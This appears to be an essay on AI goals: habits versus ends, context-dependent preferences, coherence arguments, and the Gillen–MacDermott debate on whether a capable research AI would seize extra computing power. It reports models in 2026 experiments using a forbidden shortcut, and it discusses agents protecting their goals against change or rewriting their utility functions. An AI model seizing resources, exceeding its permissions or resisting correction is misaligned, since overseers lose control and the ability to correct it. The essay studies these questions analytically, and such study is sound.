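An observer who visits only on day 1 cannot tell the three agents apart, because all of them take the key. If the observer visits only on day 11 and sees an agent take it, the key is no longer just a means to opening the door. But the odds are only 2 to 1 that the agent takes it as an end rather than out of habit, assuming the two were equally likely beforehand. If the only visit were on day 31, the odds would be 8 to 1. Watching every morning from day 1 to day 11 is much more informative than either single visit, because an agent acting out of habit would take the key on all 11 mornings only about once in 45 times, if the habit affects each morning independently.

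These figures depend on knowing how fast the habit fades. Over the month, a habit that took ten years to halve would look just like an end. The agent that wants the key as a means could also keep taking it for weeks if it never noticed the new handle, or if the key opened a cupboard that the observer didn't know about. Ends can fade too, as when people tire of hobbies they once loved.

The language model that took a useless key in 17% of runs didn't learn from one run to the next in Arghal and colleagues' tests. More runs would therefore measure that rate more precisely but could not show whether the tendency would fade. To find out, someone would have to train the model further on grids with useless keys.

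Reflection can help to separate a habit from an end. When someone points out the new handle, one person may say "Oh yes, I keep doing that" and another "I know, I like having it with me." But some habits survive reflection. Allport mentions the writer W. E. Leonard, who traced an intense phobia to a childhood fright from a locomotive. Leonard could explain why he had once been afraid, but not why he still was, and the explanation didn't cure him. His fear persisted, and he did not accept the sacrifices it forced on him. An observer who considered only whether the behaviour persisted and what he gave up for it would put him with the workman.

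A better test would be to offer each of them an easy way to stop. Leonard would presumably have taken a painless cure, whereas the workman would refuse a pill that made him content with shoddy joints. Refusal isn't conclusive, since a person may distrust the pill.

### An answer for one period of life

Allport held that motives are "always contemporary", so an observer should study what drives a person now instead of tracing it back to childhood. By the same reasoning, what an observer learns about a person's present motives may not hold at other times. In one of his examples, a student takes a subject because the college requires it and ends up absorbed in it for life. An observer who tested the student in the first term and again ten years later could correctly conclude that studying was at first a means and later an end.

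This is a problem for methods that combine observations from several environments. Suppose an observer watches an agent in the original locked room in January and in the spring room in June. In January the agent wants the key only for what it leads to, and takes it 80% of the time. By June it has come to like taking keys, and also takes the one on the spring 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the agent's ends stayed the same will conclude that it liked taking keys all along. Going back to the original room wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the agent would take the key there 80% of the time either way. The observer needed to use the spring room in January too, when the agent would have taken the key 50% of the time.

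Repeated tests in the same room also distinguish a goal that began as a means from one that depends on context. A goal that depends on the colour of a lamp disappears when the colour changes and returns when the original colour is restored. If the agent leaves the key on the spring half the time in January but only a fifth of the time in June, in the same room under the same lamp, the situation can't explain the difference, so the cause must lie in the agent. It may have acquired a new end or a habit, or forgotten about the spring.

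## Whether a capable agent would keep context-dependent goals

Suppose an agent prefers item A in the morning and item B in the evening. Having the preferred item for half a day is worth 3 to it, having the other is worth 0, and a trader charges 1 per swap. The agent pays for B each evening and for A each morning, so after a full day it has the same item and is 2 poorer. This looks like a money pump, and people often cite money pumps as the reason capable agents would not have goals that change with the situation.

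But if the agent has one utility function that includes the time of day, the trader isn't exploiting it. Swapping earns the agent 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 a day, while keeping A earns 3. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They got the round trip they wanted, even though the airline could claim to have pumped money out of them.

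The result is different if two goals take turns. In the morning the agent wants A at all hours, and in the evening it wants B at all hours. By its morning standard, a day of swapping is worth 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and a day with A throughout is worth 6. In the morning it would pay up to 5 for a lock that stopped it from giving up A that evening. The agent with a single utility function would refuse even a free lock, because the lock would reduce the day's value from 4 to 3. The two agents trade identically until they are offered a lock, just as the steady and shifting lamp agents behaved identically until they were offered vouchers.

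Economists have studied such locks since the 1950s. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and ignore him if he begs for release. Strotz says someone might care more about drinking champagne on 26 September than on another day because it is their birthday or because the date is close. A birthday stays on the same date, so a plan that allows for it in spring still looks right in September. The birthday case is like the utility function that includes the time of day.

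People can reverse a plan as the pleasures they are choosing between get closer. Suppose a person gives full weight to today's pleasures, a weight of 0.5 to tomorrow's and 0.4 to those of the day after. On Monday, they compare a pleasure of 10 on Tuesday with one of 15 on Wednesday. Wednesday's is worth more (6 against 5), so they plan to wait. On Tuesday, Wednesday's pleasure is worth only 7.5 against 10, so they no longer want to wait. In Strotz's model, people are sure to keep to their plans only if the weight falls by the same proportion over every equal stretch of time, for example from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64.

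Someone who foresees that their preferences will reverse can use what Strotz calls precommitment, restricting their later choices by buying a lock, for example, or they can choose the best plan among those they will follow. An agent with alternating goals could therefore be harder for traders to exploit. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes cases in which people never revise their plans even though their tastes change, which can make them less likely to accept losing bets.

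Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, treat the choice of a lock as evidence, because an observer can see it but can't see what people expect of themselves. For example, someone might choose a savings account that doesn't allow early withdrawals over one that does. This suggests that they expect to want the money early and disapprove of that now. But Gul and Pesendorfer also offer an explanation in which the person's preferences never change. Applied to items A and B, the agent would have this ranking at all times:

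A with no chance to swap > B > A with a chance to swap.

Such an agent buys the lock in the morning and takes B in the evening if it has no lock. It would rather not be tempted by B, but when it is, it prefers giving in to resisting. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that no finite set of choices can distinguish changing tastes from a stable preference that includes temptation. An observer can therefore use the lock to tell whether the agent has one goal or two only if they assume that the agent doesn't care about options it leaves unused.

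### Does an agent have to protect its present goal?

An agent has a reason to buy the lock only if it cares in the morning about what happens in the evening. If each goal concerned only its own half of the day, the goals would still alternate, but the agent would have no use for a lock. Many writers on AI expect a capable agent to look further ahead and protect its present goal, because keeping a goal makes the agent more likely to achieve it.

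The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that giving up a goal never involves failing to take the means to a goal the agent has. Until the agent gives up the goal, it hasn't failed to achieve it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. They conclude that abandoning a goal wouldn't be a mistake in choosing means, but they don't predict that agents will do so.

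In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. Painting it will take two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one. Southan answered that not achieving a goal she no longer has isn't a failure by her own standard.

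The disagreement is largely about what having a goal involves. Marian has an obvious reason to press the button if wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to be blue on Wednesday no matter what she wants by then. Another participant argued that AI systems will probably have goals like this, because people do and current systems seem to. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a prediction about the systems people will build and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

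*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes the distinction mathematically. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues prove that it will change its utility function if it can, since it could give itself one that assigns the highest score to everything. An "ignorant" agent, which doesn't consider how changing itself would affect its later actions, might or might not change itself. According to a participant in the discussion of Southan's paper, Everitt and colleagues also conclude that an agent resists changes to its goal if it judges the future by its present goal.

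To apply these distinctions, suppose that in the morning someone offers the agent not only the lock but also a free pill that would make it prefer A at all hours. The table shows how much each agent values a day by the standard it uses when it chooses.

| Agent | No lock or pill | Lock | Pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function that includes the time of day | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Alternating goals, each judging the whole day | 1 | 6 | 6 |
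| Alternating goals, judging each moment by the goal it will have then | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The agent with one utility function refuses both offers, while the agent whose morning goal covers the whole day accepts both. The hedonistic agent refuses the lock but takes the pill, because once it preferred A, it would be just as satisfied with A and would save the fees. An observer who offered only the lock would confuse the hedonistic agent with the agent that has one utility function.

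### Coherence as a pressure

Alternating goals are wasteful even when no trader exploits them. Swapping yields only 1 a day by either goal's standard. If the agent instead tossed a coin once and kept the winning item permanently, the expected yield by either standard would be half of 6, or 3 a day. The agent therefore has a reason to settle the conflict, provided it can stick to the result. Writers on AI often generalise this into the claim that sufficiently capable agents will be coherent, meaning that their choices will fit a single utility function.

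Shah replied that some utility function fits any behaviour, so coherence doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense. Grace accepts the mathematics but thinks he draws the wrong conclusion. A consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. And an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can describe its behaviour that way, since coherence also depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

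She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting. In the other, a couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other drive. The second car will probably move once the couple settle their argument.

Her other example is a software assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it originally had for $5. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals, but if it really wants a better membership and more money, and has been weighing them inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

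According to Grace, an agent under this pressure may notice the waste and correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent competitors may replace it. She expects correction to leave an agent's goals close to where they were. If it has been treating a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades. It would then pursue much the same things with less waste, and so more forcefully.

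The argument doesn't apply to every goal that depends on context. Grace considers an agent that values red balls at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. She agrees that it faces no obvious pressure from within, because it is coherent. The same is true of the agent that wants A in the morning and B in the evening, if it has one utility function. But such an agent might still come under pressure from outside. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money, and the owner has a reason to change the agent.

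Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent, and the argument may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also suggests that competition may favour agents that act like maximisers, because agents with circular preferences end up poorer. It adds that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power, since exact maximisation means comparing an enormous number of possible futures. A real agent might therefore do better to tolerate some conflict than to use computing power to find and remove it.

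### Thornley and preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety often claim that theorems show any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser risks pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines the cited theorems and finds that none of them proves the claim.

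The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't show that an agent loses anything by breaking their conditions. Other arguments show that an agent can lose money on bets if its beliefs break the laws of probability, but those arguments don't restrict its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

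Thornley concentrates on completeness, pointing out that an agent might neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

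A gap in someone's preferences seems to allow a money pump. They might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with something worse than they started with. Thornley answers that they can follow a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

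The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming and its preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent gave up X and now has to choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z. The policy rules out Y. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then both options are worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

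This matters for context-dependent goals because some of them can naturally be described using preference gaps. The lamp agent, for example, might have no preference between a key under the red lamp and a coin under the green. Thornley suggests in an online comment that a different kind of conditional goal, one that applies only to plans that have passed a check, might also involve incomplete preferences. If he is right about gaps, an agent could keep goals like these without becoming an expected-utility maximiser or losing out in trades.

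His policy also makes an agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that has just given up the egg refuses the egg minus a dollar, while one that has only ever had the album might accept it. An observer who didn't know about the earlier offer could easily conclude that the agent's goals had changed.

One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that its title is wrong, and that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of making the argument. Part of this dispute is about what counts as a coherence theorem. But Thornley needs only one way for an agent to have gaps in its preferences and still avoid sure losses, and his policy provides one under the conditions he states. He doesn't show that training would produce an agent that follows this policy.

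### The case against strong coherence

The blogger DragonGod makes a more sweeping objection in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*. A strongly coherent system would choose actions to maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod thinks people and animals don't work this way, and that systems produced by machine learning probably won't either. On this view, values are "contextual influences on decision making" that past rewards have strengthened or weakened.

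DragonGod's main evidence is biological. Fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people value them for their own sake, so evolution didn't produce creatures with reproduction as their one fixed end. This is evidence that a selection process can leave an agent with many ends, but weaker evidence that those ends depend on the situation, since a person may value friendship all the time and act on it only when friends are around. DragonGod describes the whole argument as low-confidence speculation.

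One reader replied that contextual values and increasing coherence are compatible. As agents develop, their values might interfere with one another less, and agents might resolve the conflicts they notice and care about. They still wouldn't want to become utility maximisers in every respect, because this would mean changing themselves in ways their existing preferences oppose. DragonGod makes a similar point by asking whether readers would take a pill that turned them into maximisers of a simple utility function.

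Another reader objected that agents who would refuse the pill might still build strongly coherent machines. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design such machines and that training doesn't produce them. The reader thought one could be built, if inefficiently, by putting any mind in a loop that proposes plans and scores them against a fixed goal. If so, strongly coherent agents might one day exist alongside the others, but that is no reason to think the others would lose their context-dependent goals.

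Whether an agent counts as coherent also depends on how simple its utility function has to be. A third reader pointed out that a language model trained to predict text doesn't pursue one narrow goal, but its behaviour in one context doesn't undermine its behaviour in another. The model could count as highly coherent if its utility function is allowed to be as broad and detailed as its training. The agent that wants A in the morning and B in the evening is coherent in the same sense.

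### The research agent

Gillen and MacDermott's dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, is about what capability requires rather than what rationality requires. MacDermott distinguishes two kinds of system. The first works towards one fixed goal in every context. The second can work towards goals well, but its goals, if it has any, may depend on the context. He thinks that high capability implies only the second, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen believes that high capability brings long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that agents don't keep context-dependent goals after reflection.

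Their main example is the AI that carries out a six-month research project and never considers breaking into a server for more computing power. Gillen first suggested that such an AI might combine its goal with a prohibition. He accepted that this AI could exist and remain stable, because the prohibition would be as much a part of what it wanted as finishing the project. But he thought training the right prohibitions into an AI would be about as hard as training in the right goals.

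MacDermott suggested that an AI that learned from human examples might combine human-like tactics in new ways, but might never think of seizing computing power if that wasn't among the tactics. He added that a system's planning could be more general in some areas than in others. It might choose chess moves by searching ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it had heard. It might also know how someone could break into a server without ever using that knowledge in its own plans.

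Gillen answered that research depends on a very general habit of thought: noticing that some knowledge is missing, finding it and using it. An AI would have practised this in thousands of situations. He thought it would be strange if the AI did this throughout a project but not when it needed more computing power. If it had learned the habit too narrowly, it would also fail at the new problems that make research difficult.

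MacDermott doubted that a system must do more internal planning to plan better. Two chess programs might search ahead in the same way, but one might play far better because it has learned to evaluate positions more accurately. He expected AI systems to improve similarly, by learning more and better habits that add up to competent behaviour.

Gillen's test is whether a system keeps working towards its goal when it meets a new kind of obstacle. He calls this robust planning, and thinks stored habits help least in such cases. He thought the language models of the time (he mentions OpenAI's o1) mostly lacked it. For example, when given an easy version of a well-known riddle, they often repeated the answer to the original. He therefore didn't want to predict how a capable research AI would behave from how those models generalised.

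He then made what he considered his central claim, that in any really new six-month project he could find more than ten steps that differed more from the AI's training than seeking extra computing power does. He argued that if the AI could manage those steps, it could seek computing power too. MacDermott said he could not refute this and needed to think about it. Both admitted that "different" was poorly defined, since what matters is how different two tasks are for the learning system, not how different they look to people.

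MacDermott later objected that even simple knowledge can depend on context. A language model may be able to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Gillen agreed that some knowledge is harder to retrieve, but his claim was that the procedure for looking for it, such as thinking of related things or considering where the answer might be found, doesn't depend on the topic.

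### "Blah", the letter g and a research style

MacDermott used three thought experiments to argue that training can give a competent planner limits that aren't goals. In Gillen and MacDermott's simplest case, developers train a capable model to output only "blah" whenever its prompt contains "blah". MacDermott was more than 80% confident that the model would usually learn a simple response for those prompts and wouldn't use its planning to look for ways of saying "blah".

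Gillen pointed out that the behaviour alone can't show this. The model might instead find "blah" beautiful, believe that someone will punish it for saying anything else, or have something like a compulsion. He also mentioned a string of letters and digits that language models have seen many times and that, as far as he knew, always ends in Q. A model can presumably still write it with a different ending if asked, so a strong association doesn't always override other influences.

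MacDermott said that this made him hesitate, but he argued that the model's usual methods for predicting text also lead to the Q, so training never pushed the model to bypass them, whereas in the "blah" case they lead to the wrong answer every time. Gillen accepted this for a single word such as "blah", but not for longer and more complicated behaviour.

In the next case, developers train the model to solve difficult problems without using the letter g in its written reasoning. MacDermott expected this to change which strategies the model considered. It might use "graph aggregation" less often without having a goal of avoiding it. Gillen agreed that some shift was likely, especially on problems with many solutions. If a problem had only one solution, he expected the model to find it however many g's the solution contained, because training would have heavily penalized failure on such problems.

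In the last case, another model reads the AI's reasoning and rewards it for resembling the work of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott thought this would limit the ideas the AI considered without changing its goals, so it might overlook effective strategies. Gillen was less certain, because the training might change the AI's preferences, habits or memory, or make it respect Schmidhuber and imitate him for that reason. Each of these changes would produce the same style during training but could lead to different behaviour later.

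Gillen conceded that many things besides goals influence what an agent does, and said that he should have made this clear earlier. By this point, they disagreed mainly about whether such influences last. Gillen thought that an AI that had spent six months on research and read other people's work might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas. It could then practise having them, or ask others how they did it. If its style of thinking were one of its goals, it might keep that style even after learning that it made the research worse.

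Reflection is therefore more likely to change an agent's habits and blind spots than its ends. This is hard to reconcile with Gillen's opening claim that context-dependent goals are unstable, at least if the claim covers an AI with one utility function that values a research style only in certain contexts. Such an AI would have no more reason to remove that preference than the time-dependent agent has to stop wanting B in the evening. Gillen's claim is more convincing for goals that alternate, because an agent pursuing one has a reason to weaken the other. It is also more convincing for limits that the agent never wanted. The dialogue ended before reflection was discussed in detail.

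### Limiting reflection

In the comments under *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant tried to put MacDermott's view in its strongest form. Training might build patterns such as "things a person wouldn't do" so deeply into an AI that they usually overrode its planning, with a small loss of capability. Reflection would be the biggest threat to these patterns. Developers could try to reduce that threat by training the AI on examples in which it didn't reflect, even when reflecting would obviously have helped.

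Another commenter hoped for a "sweet spot", where an AI plans well enough to be useful but doesn't examine the conflicts between its rules. He thought people can be like this, and gave the example of an accountant who works for the Nazis for 40 years and thinks only about the accounts. The first participant found the example unconvincing because an accountant can do routine work without questioning it, while hard problems regularly require people to give up a strategy and think again.

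The commenter accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought. He still hoped that developers could block reflection above a certain level, so that an AI could reconsider its methods but not its basic rules. The other participant agreed that this was possible in principle, but thought that it would require a deep understanding of how the AI worked inside, and that ordinary training couldn't be relied on to create a block that would still hold after the AI had spent six months on a seemingly impossible problem and the block was in the way of a solution.

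### What each side predicts

Suppose the research AI runs out of computing power and none of its usual methods helps. Gillen predicts that an AI able to overcome the other new obstacles in its project will look for more computing power wherever it can find it, unless a goal or prohibition rules this out. MacDermott thinks the AI may keep trying familiar kinds of solution, and may fail, even though it could describe a break-in that would get it more computing power if asked. He claims only that a very useful AI could behave this way, not that every AI would.

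Gillen and MacDermott also differ on what should happen as AI systems improve. On Gillen's view, the gap between what an AI knows and what it uses in its plans should shrink as it gets better at new problems, and a limit that isn't a goal should wear away during a long project. On MacDermott's view, neither has to happen, because the AI could improve by learning better habits within the same limits.

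Experiments from 2026 give each side some support. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure in their office jobs, some language models used a forbidden shortcut, as Gillen would expect. In most runs, however, the models didn't use the shortcut and left the job unfinished. This restraint may still fit Gillen's view, because the rules usually prohibited the shortcut and Gillen accepts that a prohibition can be stable if the AI treats it as part of what it wants. The jobs were also far shorter than six months, so they are a poor test of whether limits weaken over time.

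A better test would separate options that an AI rejects from options that never occur to it. Researchers could check that the AI knows about an unusual but permitted solution to a hard task, then give it the task and see whether it uses that solution. If it doesn't, they could mention the solution in passing and let it continue. An AI that had overlooked the option should now take it, whereas one with a goal or prohibition against it should still refuse. Repeating the test on longer tasks and with more capable systems would show whether AIs begin to find such solutions without the hint, as Gillen predicts.
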